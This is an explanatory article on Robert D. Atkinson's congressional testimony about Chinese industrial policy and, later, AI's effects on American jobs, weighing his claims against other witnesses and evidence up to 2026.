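# Robert D. Atkinson's congressional testimony on technology competition and AI

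## Who Atkinson is, and what he told Congress about China up to 2019

Robert D. Atkinson is an American policy analyst who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that works on technology and economic policy. He has testified before Congress more than 30 times. Starting in 2017, he argued in a series of these appearances that China's government was trying to take over the industries the United States led. He first listed artificial intelligence as one of these industries, and later addressed it as a subject of its own.

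Atkinson has a doctorate in city and regional planning. According to his official ITIF biography, *Robert D. Atkinson*, he was a project director at the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised lawmakers on technical questions. He later ran an economic policy council in Rhode Island and a technology project at the Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank. He founded ITIF in 2006. Every administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's gave him an advisory post. Under Barack Obama he co-chaired a group of Chinese and American experts on innovation policy, and under Biden he sat on the Export-Import Bank's council on competition with China. Daniel Castro, who had worked at ITIF since 2007, succeeded him as president on 4 May 2026, as ITIF announced that day. Atkinson remains a senior fellow.

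Congressional committees hold hearings to gather evidence for legislation and to oversee the government. The majority party picks most of the witnesses, and the minority usually picks at least one. Each witness files written testimony, a prepared statement for the hearing record, and then speaks for about five minutes before members ask questions. House witnesses also file a "truth in testimony" form, and the witness list for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *China's Technological Rise* includes examples. Some committees put witnesses under oath. Lawmakers also invite people to less formal forums and roundtables, generally without an oath or a formal hearing record, though guests often publish their prepared remarks.

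### Innovation mercantilism

ITIF calls it innovation mercantilism when a state uses subsidies, closed markets, forced technology transfer and theft to win advanced industries from other countries. Advanced industries are those that depend on complex technology and heavy research spending, such as semiconductors, aircraft, drugs and robotics. Atkinson described the sequence at length in a written statement of September 2018, included in the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *Countering China* (2018).

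A Chinese firm first acquires foreign technology by purchase, pressure or theft. The government subsidizes the firm and keeps foreign competitors out of the home market, so that it can grow on safe sales. State banks then finance its expansion abroad. By this stage China has more factory capacity than the world needs, and its firms sell below cost. Foreign companies lose the profits that would have funded research on the next generation of a product, so they fall behind and lose more sales.

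The last step does so much damage because advanced industries have high fixed costs. Suppose a chip costs $6 billion to design and $20 apiece to make, and sells for $100. A company that sells 100 million of them makes a $2 billion profit, which it can put toward the next design. If a subsidized rival takes 40 million of those sales, the company loses $1.2 billion, even though its chip is just as good. A shirt maker that loses 40 percent of its orders shrinks by roughly 40 percent, but a chip maker may have to leave the market. This mechanism doesn't depend on theft, so ending theft would leave most of it in place.

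Atkinson drew much of his material from China's plans. Under a 2006 program, the country was to master 402 core technologies. Made in China 2025, which Beijing issued in 2015, focused on ten sectors and came with market-share targets. By 2025 Chinese producers were to hold 80 percent of the home market for high-end computer-controlled machine tools, 70 percent for robots and their core parts, and 50 percent for industrial software. Atkinson read these figures as a rejection of comparative advantage, the principle that countries should make what they make most efficiently and trade for the rest. He argued that China wanted to supply nearly all its own advanced products while still selling freely to everyone else.

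High-speed rail is his best-developed example. In 2004 China's cabinet changed its railway strategy, and the railway ministry launched three tenders for foreign trains. Bidders had to work with domestic partners, hand over key technology and let the finished trains carry a Chinese brand. The order was so large that no manufacturer could ignore it. The state-owned company that resulted now has virtually the whole Chinese market. It also exports trains, supported by the equivalent of $30 billion in export finance that a state bank announced in 2017.

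Atkinson's totals are less reliable than his individual examples. He put Chinese subsidies to paper, auto parts and steel in the 2000s at almost $100 billion, but the amounts he listed add up to $88 billion, and none of the three is a frontier technology industry. He put semiconductor subsidies at $160 billion or more. At the same hearing, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said Beijing had earmarked $90–100 billion, and his written statement said the central government's fund had so far committed about $21 billion. Atkinson also cited $600 billion a year as the cost of intellectual property theft, while the subcommittee's chairman, Will Hurd, gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion. Even the lower subsidy figures describe a very large program, but they don't show how much of the announced money reached factories.

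### April 2017: confrontation with allies

Atkinson testified before the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific on 26 April 2017. In the transcript (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017), he argues that China had spent 15 years taking low- and mid-technology manufacturing and was now going after the industries where America was strongest. He said textile production could come back if the dollar fell far enough, but semiconductors and aerospace would be "really, really hard" to recover. Jobs in advanced industries also pay about 75 percent more than the average American wage, according to ITIF's summary of the testimony.

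Semiconductors were his main example. China meant to stop importing chips within 20 years, and XMC, a company owned by a provincial government, was building a subsidized memory plant covering a square kilometer. He warned that the plant would flood the market when it opened and probably bankrupt some foreign producers. In the transcript, he also credits the United States with a $420 billion trade surplus in chips. That cannot be right, because Neuffer's association put the entire world market at $412 billion in 2017 and the American surplus at a little over $6 billion.

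Atkinson proposed "constructive, alliance-backed confrontation", a term from a report that ITIF (2017) had released that March. He thought earlier administrations had failed by relying on dialogue, in the hope that China would give up its practices once it saw the benefits of open trade. The report also rejected economic nationalism, and with it the alternative of unilateral tariffs. He argued that China depended less on the American market than it once had, so the United States could no longer put enough pressure on it alone. Japan, Germany, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom had suffered from the same practices, and together they could make change Beijing's best option.

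Atkinson made several specific recommendations to Congress. He wanted trade officials to stop fighting with allies over what he called minor irritants. He also wanted the National Intelligence Council to have a unit that tracked which technologies China was pursuing. He said the U.S. government had not even translated some of the Chinese planning documents. Finally, he wanted lawmakers to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. CFIUS had approved the sale of the printer maker Lexmark to a Chinese company that, he said, had received $2.6 billion from its government to make the purchase.

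In the questioning recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *China's Technological Rise* (2017), Brad Sherman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked for something blunter, a plan that would halve the trade deficit. Atkinson said he wished he had a simple answer, and that the United States had to work with its allies "to inflict real pain on China" if it would not change. Sherman proposed a 20 percent tariff on everything as a start. Atkinson never offered the number Sherman wanted, evidently because he was concerned with which industries America kept. A country can balance its trade by exporting soybeans without keeping those industries. Atkinson was more direct when Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, asked about sanctions on companies that steal American technology. He said yes, and suggested picking four or five practices, including cyber theft, and setting deadlines with consequences.

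Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, agreed that subsidies threatened American high technology. But he put the exchange rate first, and said China's currency might have to rise by 35 or 40 percent to rebalance world trade. Sherman reasonably asked why Beijing had to intervene to stop the currency falling further if it was already too cheap. Two years later Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Senate that since 2014 China had more often propped its currency up, though he still thought its value mattered.

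Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disagreed with the emphasis on theft. He said China did steal but also innovated, and cited its quantum communications satellite. He made the point again beside Atkinson in September 2018, saying it would be "a horrible mistake" to think China would fall behind if theft stopped. In his written testimony that day, Atkinson gave far more space to the ways China acquires foreign technology than to what it had invented. Cheng's objection weakens the hope of holding China back by guarding American secrets, but not the scale argument, because a subsidized competitor is more dangerous if it can also innovate.

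### July 2018: a prediction with a date

In April 2017 Atkinson asked members to "at least consider" a world in which, 15 years on, American technology jobs were "dramatically reduced". He gave a similar warning on 11 July 2018, at a joint hearing of two House Foreign Affairs subcommittees. According to ITIF's summary of his testimony, the United States might, without aggressive action, have significantly fewer jobs within two decades because of Chinese policies, in industries including semiconductors, computers, biopharmaceuticals, aerospace, the internet, digital media and automobiles.

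That sets a date of 2038, or 2032 for the earlier version. The forecast will be hard to check because Atkinson gave no number for "significantly" and made it conditional on American inaction, which ended almost at once. By September Congress had passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which tightened the screening of foreign purchases that he had complained about. If the jobs are still there in 2038, he could attribute their survival to the American response, and if they are gone, researchers will still have to separate the effect of Chinese policy from that of automation and ordinary competition.

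Atkinson acknowledged that whether action could succeed was "an open question". The July summary gives three reasons: the limits of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Trump administration's unwillingness to enlist allies who were often reluctant anyway, and American leverage that had shrunk over the previous decade. These are serious admissions for a strategy built on alliances. The best support for the strategy came that September from Neuffer, who described two cases in which China retreated under joint pressure from the United States, Europe and Japan: its 2004 attempt to impose its own wireless security standard on imported equipment, and its 2009 attempt to require censorship software on every computer sold in the country. But each case involved a single regulation, while Atkinson was asking China to abandon the core of its industrial strategy.

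In January 2017 Atkinson also testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but is not a congressional committee. According to ITIF (2017), he acknowledged that some Chinese investment was a net gain for the American economy, though at least a third came from state-owned enterprises. On 9 May 2018 he and Michael Wessel, a member of that commission, testified at a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee hearing titled "A Multilateral and Strategic Response to International Predatory Economic Practices" (Wessel, 2018). Atkinson wrote in his statement for the hearing that China was "in its own league", as quoted by the Alliance for American Manufacturing.

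### September 2018: the case on forced technology transfer

Atkinson testified before the House Oversight subcommittee on information technology on 26 September 2018, when the United States and China were in a tariff war. Most of his written statement deals with how Chinese firms obtain foreign technology. He argued that forced transfer dwarfed the other methods. In 35 restricted sectors, including automobiles and commercial aircraft, Chinese law required foreign investors to take a local partner. In other sectors, officials demanded technology orally rather than in writing, because China's WTO commitments forbade such demands. One telecommunications executive told ITIF that he had opened a Beijing laboratory with more than 500 people because he could not otherwise have sold to Chinese networks.

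Much of the evidence consists of anecdotes and business surveys like these. An exception is a 2016 study by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Emilio Raiteri, which measured a modest bias against foreign applicants. In technologies China considered strategic, foreign patent applications were 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to succeed than local ones, other things equal. Atkinson's claims about acquisitions went further than his own sources supported. He had told the House in 2017 that the Chinese buy American technology companies for "one and only one reason", to take the technology. The 2018 statement cites an estimate that this motive lay behind 30 percent of deals by private Chinese firms and 46 percent of those by state-owned ones. The estimate covers Chinese foreign investment in general, so the share among technology companies may well be higher, but these figures are far below the 100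 percent his claim implies.

Under several of his recommendations, the United States would have treated Chinese firms as China treated American ones. He wanted to shut Chinese firms out of American banking and securities markets and to end an antitrust exemption for mergers between Chinese state-owned enterprises. He also called for a WTO case over China's failure to disclose subsidies, and backed a Senate bill requiring a national economic security strategy. At home he asked for more research funding, a better research tax credit, more scientific and technical talent, and money for the Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports.

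Atkinson said that Google's entry into China would be "completely in the American interest", even if the company complied with Chinese law, because it would take market share from the Chinese search firm Baidu. This was odd advice at a hearing that Hurd had opened by talking about Chinese censorship and the detention of Uighur Muslims. It follows from the scale argument, in which every sale that a Chinese champion loses is a gain and little else matters.

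Hurd said he was looking for tactics other than tariffs, and the senior Democrat, Robin Kelly, said tariffs were hurting farmers in Illinois. Neuffer wanted no tariffs on semiconductors at all. He explained that Chinese firms sold almost no chips in the United States, and that most chips imported from China were American ones returning from final assembly.

### February 2019: Rubio's committee

On 27 February 2019 Atkinson testified to the Senate Small Business Committee, whose chairman, Marco Rubio, had just published a report on Made in China 2025. The transcript is in the Senate Small Business and Entrepreneurship Committee's *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry* (2019). Atkinson used most of his time to endorse four ideas in Rubio's report:

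- China can innovate as well as copy, as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan learned to do.
- Trade with a mercantilist country can lower the welfare of the United States as a whole, beyond the harm to particular workers and towns.
- Governments have more choices than laissez-faire and heavy-handed industrial policy. Every American governor, of either party, has an economic development strategy.
- Washington must press China and improve its own policies at the same time.

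The second point is the boldest, because economists generally hold that trade makes a country richer overall even when some of its people lose by it. Subsidized goods also save buyers money. For Atkinson to be right, the research and industries that America loses must be worth more than those savings. The scale argument explains how this could happen, but he gave the senators no estimate to show whether it had.

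Atkinson overreached on the first point when he named jet aircraft among the industries in which China had already gained "considerable advantage". Setser, who testified alongside him, did not think China was close to matching American capabilities in aerospace, and thought it lagged in most fields apart from telecommunications equipment.

Atkinson wanted the Small Business Administration to give more of its help to firms that faced foreign competition. He said that only 7.5 percent of the loans in its main program went to manufacturers, while the agency financed liquor stores that would exist anyway. He also proposed giving small companies vouchers of about $25,000 to buy help from federal laboratories and universities, and letting them spend part of a federal research grant on bringing the result to market.

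Atkinson wanted much tougher measures against Chinese firms that had grown on stolen technology or large subsidies. His model was the U.S. action against Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that, he said, had received stolen designs and about $3 billion from China's semiconductor fund. The U.S. government had stopped an American supplier from selling the company equipment, and Atkinson reported that it had since announced it was going bankrupt. He asked for broader powers to block equipment sales, imports and access to American finance in such cases. Mitt Romney had asked for remedies faster than the WTO, and this was the most forceful one Atkinson gave him. Under American antidumping law, Atkinson said, a company has to wait until it can prove damage, and by then it has often failed.

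Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, agreed with Atkinson about the threat and the need for allies. She had more faith in the WTO than he did, and wanted the United States eventually to rejoin the Pacific trade agreement it had left. Atkinson thought legal cases wouldn't work because China was too good at keeping its demands unwritten. He preferred what he called results-oriented trade, the approach Ronald Reagan took to Japan in the 1980s, in which success is measured by whether the practice stops.

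They differed most sharply over forced technology transfer. Glaser said it ranked fairly low among the complaints of American companies in China, citing a new American Chamber of Commerce survey in which 53 percent wanted clearer and fairer regulation and intellectual property came second. Atkinson replied that forced transfer mattered more, and that companies had reasons to leave it off a survey. He may be right about that. He told the committee that a minister had warned an American company it would never sell in China again if it brought a WTO case. But in his own 2018 statement he had relied on business surveys, including one in which 20 percent of companies said they had been asked to transfer technology in the previous three years. He also cited 6,000 new joint ventures in China, a count that includes willing partners. Research showing that technology from joint ventures spreads to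 other Chinese firms in the same industry was better support, though it doesn't measure coercion.

Setser said an American aircraft maker would accept a joint venture partly because China might otherwise give the business to a European one. He suggested that the two sides agree informally not to compete in ways that help China. This is the clearest argument anyone made at these hearings for Atkinson's alliance, since China's leverage over each company comes from its ability to choose a competitor instead.

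The witnesses held similar views of the trade deal that the Trump administration was then negotiating with China. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked what the deal would be worth if China only promised to buy more American goods. Atkinson called such a deal "a vast mistake" that would leave the United States selling raw materials to China while China kept the valuable work. Glaser said it would waste the leverage President Trump had tried to build.

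Fourteen months later, ITIF was less hopeful about changing China's behavior. ITIF's *The Case for a National Industrial Strategy to Counter China's Technological Rise* (2020) argued that pressure on Beijing was still necessary, but that its success was "increasingly doubtful" and that even success would not be enough. It said the federal government also needed its own industrial strategy to support the industries the country could not do without.

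## November 2023: AI and jobs at the Senate AI Insight Forum

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of Congress began asking how AI would affect American jobs. Atkinson gave senators his answer on 1 November 2023, at the third AI Insight Forum. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, told the forum's guests that he had invited them so that senators could "listen and learn", and that their insights would supplement the committees' work. The forum was not itself a committee hearing. He planned an hour on the risks to workers and an hour on the opportunities. The guests included union representatives, academics and, according to UVA Darden (2023), senior people from Mastercard, Indeed, Microsoft and Accenture. Atkinson called the forum a "listening session"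 in his ITIF post the next day, *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*.

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Atkinson predicted that AI would change the economy gradually, and that the change would be "manageable and positive" if Congress did more to help workers between jobs. He pointed out that people had also feared mass unemployment from earlier general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, as electricity is. President Kennedy worried about it in 1962, and in the early 1980s the AI scientist Nils Nilsson wanted leaders to give up on full employment.

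Atkinson also replied to a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that new technology put 47 percent of American employment at risk. He said the economy had since added 16 million jobs. Employment of insurance underwriters, which he described as the occupation most at risk on their list, had grown by 16.4 percent from 2013 to the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the least at risk, had shrunk by 8.9 percent. He picked these two from a long list. ITIF's own calculation across all the occupations showed that those with higher risk scores were slightly more likely to lose jobs. The correlation was 0.26, which means the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation, so the ranking had some predictive value over those eight years, but not much.

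### The insurer and the lump of labor

Atkinson traced the fear of mass unemployment to the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work is fixed, so jobs lost to automation are never replaced. His example was an insurance company that uses AI to process claims and cuts its staff by 10 percent. He granted that the affected workers "may be hurt", but said millions of customers would gain from slightly lower premiums.

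To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the insurer has 4 million customers and dismisses 1,000 of its 10,000 employees, who each cost it $100,000 a year. It saves $100 million a year and spends $20 million of that on the AI. If competition forces it to pass on the other $80 million, each customer's premium falls by $20. Customers spend that money on things like restaurant meals and haircuts, so restaurants and barbers hire more people. At $50,000 a worker, $80 million would pay for up to 1,600 jobs. If the insurer instead keeps the savings as profit or raises the pay of its remaining staff, shareholders or employees spend the money. Atkinson expected most of the new jobs to be in existing occupations, such as personal trainer.

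For this to work, people have to spend the savings, and in a recession they may not. Outside recessions, Atkinson relied on the Federal Reserve to maintain full employment. Whatever people buy also has to take human labor to produce, and if the customers spend their $20 on another online subscription, hardly anyone gets hired. Finally, the claims processors have to be able to do the new work and willing to accept its pay, which in this example is half of what they cost before. The fallacy is real, but pointing it out shows only that new jobs can replace the old ones, not that they will be as good or go to the same people.

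Atkinson's evidence that new jobs follow is mostly historical. He said American productivity had risen about sevenfold since 1900, yet unemployment was no higher. From 1850 to 2023, employment grew as fast as the labor force. ITIF had also found that occupations lost jobs faster in the 1960s, when real wages were rising strongly, than in recent decades. This is good evidence about machines that took over some tasks while people moved to others. One of his newer sources is less relevant than he implied. He quoted Tania Babina and colleagues, who found that firms investing in AI wanted more educated workers with data skills, but this finding is about the kind of workers firms wanted, not how many.

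Atkinson also cited a 2018 ITIF analysis that compared each occupation's average wage with its risk of automation. It found a correlation of −0.52, so better-paid jobs tended to be safer. The correlation between years of schooling and risk was −0.51. The riskiest group of occupations had a median wage of $32,380. Atkinson conceded that the analysis predated large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that these models might have more effect on some knowledge jobs, "particularly more routinized ones".

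This concession matters more than Atkinson suggested. If language models mainly threaten office workers with degrees, the −0.52 correlation applies to a different technology, and his plan to prepare "especially lower-skilled workers" for new jobs misses many of the people affected. Heck (2026), in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, gave a Senate subcommittee newer figures on 29 July 2026. Workers who had built their skills without a four-year degree made up 43 percent of those in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, but 68 percent of the workers whose savings, age or local economy left them least able to cope with losing a job. Atkinson may therefore be right to prioritize lower-skilled workers, even though the correlation behind that priority is out of date.

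### What he asked Congress to do

Atkinson wanted Congress to speed up the development and adoption of AI, to raise wages and to compete with China. He asked it to reject advice to support only AI that complements workers. If the country had followed that advice in the past, he argued, telephone operators would still be switching calls by hand, with better tools. These sentences are in ITIF's version of the statement but not in the one Schumer's office posted, Atkinson (2023). He had already made the point to the news outlet Axios, which ITIF's *Inside Schumer's workforce and high impact AI forums* (2023) quotes.

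He combined this with a fairly generous program for people who lose their jobs. In 2015 the United States ranked 33rd out of 34 countries in spending on labor market adjustment as a share of GDP. Atkinson proposed raising the federal unemployment tax on employers to pay for better benefits, and letting people take certified training without losing those benefits. He also wanted a good national website for job seekers, with free testing and counseling.

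Atkinson wanted schools to teach more statistics and computer science. He reported that 87 percent of high school students passed a geometry class and 7.7 percent passed a statistics class, and that only 53 percent of high schools taught computer science. He said states could let both subjects count toward graduation, and the federal government could offer incentives for them to do so. He also wanted more students in technical colleges and fewer taking liberal arts degrees.

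In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) endorsed more spending on technical education but otherwise came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Atkinson, who had just told him that preventing job loss should not be the goal. Schumer's first takeaway was that government must create guardrails "to prevent job displacement".

### AGI and the call for a pause

Atkinson only briefly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He complained of a "techno-panic" among people who thought AGI was "just around the corner". He wrote that machine learning and large language models "are just software", better than anything before them but limited. He listed things AI could not do, including fighting a fire, repairing plumbing, teaching children, working as a consultant and legislating.

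He then quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared people who believe AGI is imminent to people who see a more efficient combustion engine and conclude that warp drives are near. In the "Top 10" post, the same quotation was his entire reply to a speaker who thought AGI could arrive within five years. Atkinson gave no date of his own. Brooks wrote the comparison in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so he could not have been judging the systems the senators were asking about.

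He gave the proposed pause on AI even less space. He told the senators that Elon Musk and others had signed a statement calling for "a 6-month moratorium on AI research", and that it was as if "a collective panic" had swept many experts. The letter asked laboratories only to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signers worried about losing control of AI systems as well as about jobs, but Atkinson made no argument about loss of control in his statement. He argued against slowing AI on the grounds that the fear of unemployment is mistaken and that the country needs the productivity, both of which someone who wanted a pause for safety reasons could accept.

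### Korinek and Acemoglu

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was much less sure of the future than Atkinson. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave the same forum three scenarios: AI develops like the steam engine or electricity, AGI arrives in 20 years, or AGI arrives within five. He gave each a probability of at least 10 percent. His expectations for the first scenario were much like Atkinson's, with some tasks automated and new opportunities for the affected workers.

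Korinek disagreed with Atkinson about why new jobs have always appeared. He thought they appeared because people could move to work that machines couldn't do. New jobs "consist of recombinations of existing human abilities", so a machine with all those abilities could do the new jobs too. Employers would then have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs to run. In the insurance example, customers would still save $20 and spend it, but the businesses that received the money would buy more AI instead of hiring.

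This argument doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, so calling it the lump of labor fallacy doesn't answer it. In his post, Atkinson rejected the claim that automation lowers wages, partly by arguing that labor markets set wages, not employers. That doesn't answer Korinek either, because he was describing what the labor market would do. Korinek did expect some jobs to survive because people prefer to have humans do them. His example was law-making, which Atkinson had listed among the things AI could not do. But Korinek doubted there would be enough such jobs to keep wages up.

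Atkinson and Korinek mostly disagreed about how capable AI would become. Atkinson's position holds only if AGI is too unlikely to plan for, and one analogy is weak evidence for that. Korinek's recommendations make sense even if the chance of AGI is modest. He wanted a commission to study the scenarios and a "seed" universal basic income, a nominal payment to everyone that would grow automatically if AI displaced most work. He agreed that a large basic income would be a mistake if AI followed the historical pattern. The seed version would cost little if Atkinson was right, which is a good reason to prefer it to a policy that depends on either forecast being correct.

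Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had raised a different problem three years earlier. In *Written Testimony*, Acemoglu (2020) told the House Budget Committee that the country was suffering from "excessive automation", which replaces workers without adding much to productivity. His examples were self-checkout kiosks and automated customer service. If the AI cost the insurer $95 million a year instead of $20 million, dismissing 1,000 people would still save money, but customers would gain only $1.25 each, and most of what the claims processors used to earn would go to the AI supplier. Atkinson's statement assumes that when a company automates, the savings are large enough to matter.

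Atkinson and Acemoglu agreed that productivity growth had been poor. Atkinson blamed too little investment in automation, while Acemoglu suspected too much investment in the wrong kind. Atkinson argued in his post that automation could not be the main cause of inequality, because inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when automation was raising productivity fastest. Acemoglu's explanation was that other technologies created enough new tasks for people in those decades to offset the jobs that machines took, but that from the mid-1980s new tasks no longer kept pace with the jobs lost. Areas that adopted more robots saw employment and wages fall relative to the rest of the country. This is evidence against Atkinson's claim that no good research links automation to lower wages, although a relative fall in some areas need not mean a fall for the nation.

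Acemoglu and Atkinson contradicted each other on tax. Acemoglu calculated that labor was taxed at an effective rate of over 25 percent, and equipment and software at close to zero, so a company might automate even when workers were more productive. Atkinson said that the tax code did not favor capital, because companies could deduct wages and training at once but had to deduct the cost of machinery over several years. This was no longer true by 2026. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) told the same July hearing as Heck that businesses could deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, while training got no comparable treatment. Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, wanted Congress to treat the two alike.

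Acemoglu also wanted federal research money to go to technologies that raise the demand for labor. He admitted that it might be hard to tell these apart from automation. That difficulty is the best practical argument for Atkinson's refusal to favor one over the other.

### The claims in 2026

Atkinson's central prediction, that AI would not cause mass unemployment, has held so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. Palagashvili cited a national survey in which about 95 percent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. The French Treasury is more cautious, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*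 (DG Trésor, 2026) that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs because too little time has passed and adoption by firms is still modest.

Atkinson's claim that dislocation would be "modest at worst" looks weaker for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Most of the declines are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI complements workers.

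The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. Atkinson had supported his claim with a chart of job losses, which doesn't count graduates who were never hired. Unemployment insurance, one of his remedies, also does little for people who have never had a job, although his proposals on schooling might help them.

It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it emerged before generative AI, and that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Palagashvili added that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and that some young people may have become self-employed, which payroll data would miss. In *The Early Impacts of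 AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 and found none.

Evidence from abroad is divided too. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. Statistics Canada's figures, reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), show the hiring rate for workers under 30 falling from 4 to 3.3 percent in those jobs and only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could replace people, so something other than AI was evidently hurting young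 Canadians.

The same study found that the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. Co-author Tahsin Mehdi thought firms might have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Whatever the cause, computer science is no longer the obviously safe choice it was when Atkinson recommended it.

In 2023 Atkinson said that few companies used AI "in any significant way" and that adoption would be incremental. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms early in 2026 and found that 67 percent of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. For the United States, Palagashvili reported estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the definition. Adoption has been quick by the looser definitions, but much of it is shallow. Only 31 percent of the French firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains.

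Nobody can yet judge whether the savings will reach customers, as they do in Atkinson's insurance example. Genre and Parpais reported that the French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, a moderate loss of jobs, and no significant fall in their prices. If the firms are right, owners or remaining employees will get most of the gain at first. Their spending could still create new jobs, but customers would wait longer for lower prices.

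Atkinson's remarks about the limits of AI have held up worst. In his post, he denied that AI was advancing like a tsunami and said that electricity and the combustion engine had brought faster change. He may still be right about the economy as a whole, but the claim is now very hard to defend for the abilities of the models themselves. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length, on its largely software tasks, had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

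The forum speaker's five-year prediction for AGI runs until November 2028. If METR's trend continued until then, the figure would pass 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The trend may break, and software is a small part of human intellectual work, so Atkinson could still be right about the date. But a senator who had accepted Korinek's 10 percent estimate in 2023 would have no good reason to lower it now.

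## 2024 to April 2026: economic war with China and the race in AI

Less than a year after the Senate forum, Atkinson testified about China again, in harsher terms. On 24 September 2024 he told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that China was waging a techno-economic war, meaning that it was trying to defeat the United States in technology and industry, not just compete with it. The committee's *Defending America from the Chinese Communist Party's Political Warfare, Part III* (2024) lists three other witnesses. Bradley Thayer of the Committee on the Present Danger: China and Joseph Cella, a former ambassador, were at least as alarmed as Atkinson. The Democratic minority invited the third, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

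### Why he calls it war

Atkinson (2024) began his written testimony by arguing that the Chinese Communist Party puts power ahead of consumers' welfare and even of good jobs for Chinese workers. Western governments, he said, mostly want markets to put money and workers to their most efficient use. In his view, a rising economy with that aim would keep making simpler goods for decades, and the United States would have little to worry about.

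Subsidies and closed markets serve that aim, because market forces alone would never produce the industries the party wants. COMAC, the state-owned maker of the C919 airliner, depends on subsidies and guaranteed Chinese buyers. Chinese telecom companies buy a little equipment from Ericsson and Nokia so that the market looks open, but the government effectively sets the foreign companies' share. Atkinson had long called such practices innovation mercantilism, and he now had better figures for them than in 2018. He cited an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that China spent at least 1.73 percent of GDP, or more than $248 billion, on industrial policy in 2019. He put Chinese subsidies at 4.5 times the American level relative to GDP.

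He then argued that a country can hardly ever rebuild an advanced industry, because so much of the knowledge is in the companies and their suppliers. If COMAC drove Boeing out of business, he said, "no amount of subsidies" could bring back an American maker of airliners. His own example counts against this, because the Chinese government created COMAC as an airliner manufacturer with subsidies and a protected market, and Washington could presumably try the same. That would take decades and enormous sums, which is reason enough not to lose Boeing.

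Atkinson concluded that war was "the best metaphor" for economic competition with China. He said that Japan, Europe and Canada compete fairly and accept that America will lead in some industries, but that China "wants total defeat". He expected the conflict to last at least three decades unless the Chinese Communist Party fell.

Atkinson supported his account of China's aims mainly with translated quotations, which show that influential Chinese writers regard manufacturing as the basis of national power. One planning official called AI, big data and cloud computing "the main battlefield for innovation". But politicians everywhere talk about industry in military terms, and none of the quotations is a call for other countries to have no advanced industries at all. The market-share targets he cited in 2018 are better evidence of ambition, though they were mostly for China's home market. To people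 who think China wants to be self-sufficient only because of American restrictions, Atkinson replied that its drive for leadership is older than the recent export controls. He is right about the dates, since Made in China 2025 came out in 2015. Much of his economic argument would hold even if he were wrong about motives, because a subsidized competitor takes the same sales whatever its government intends.

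Atkinson called cooperation with China "a false promise", since there is little to cooperate on if China wants its rivals' total defeat. He argued that China has more to lose from climate change than the United States but will cut emissions only when clean energy is cheaper than fossil fuels. He saw no room for joint work on fentanyl or human rights, because only China had to stop what it was doing. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, expects cooperation to bring peace, larger markets and faster technological progress. Atkinson replied that peace depends on China not invading Taiwan, and that Chinese firms would get the larger markets and the progress.

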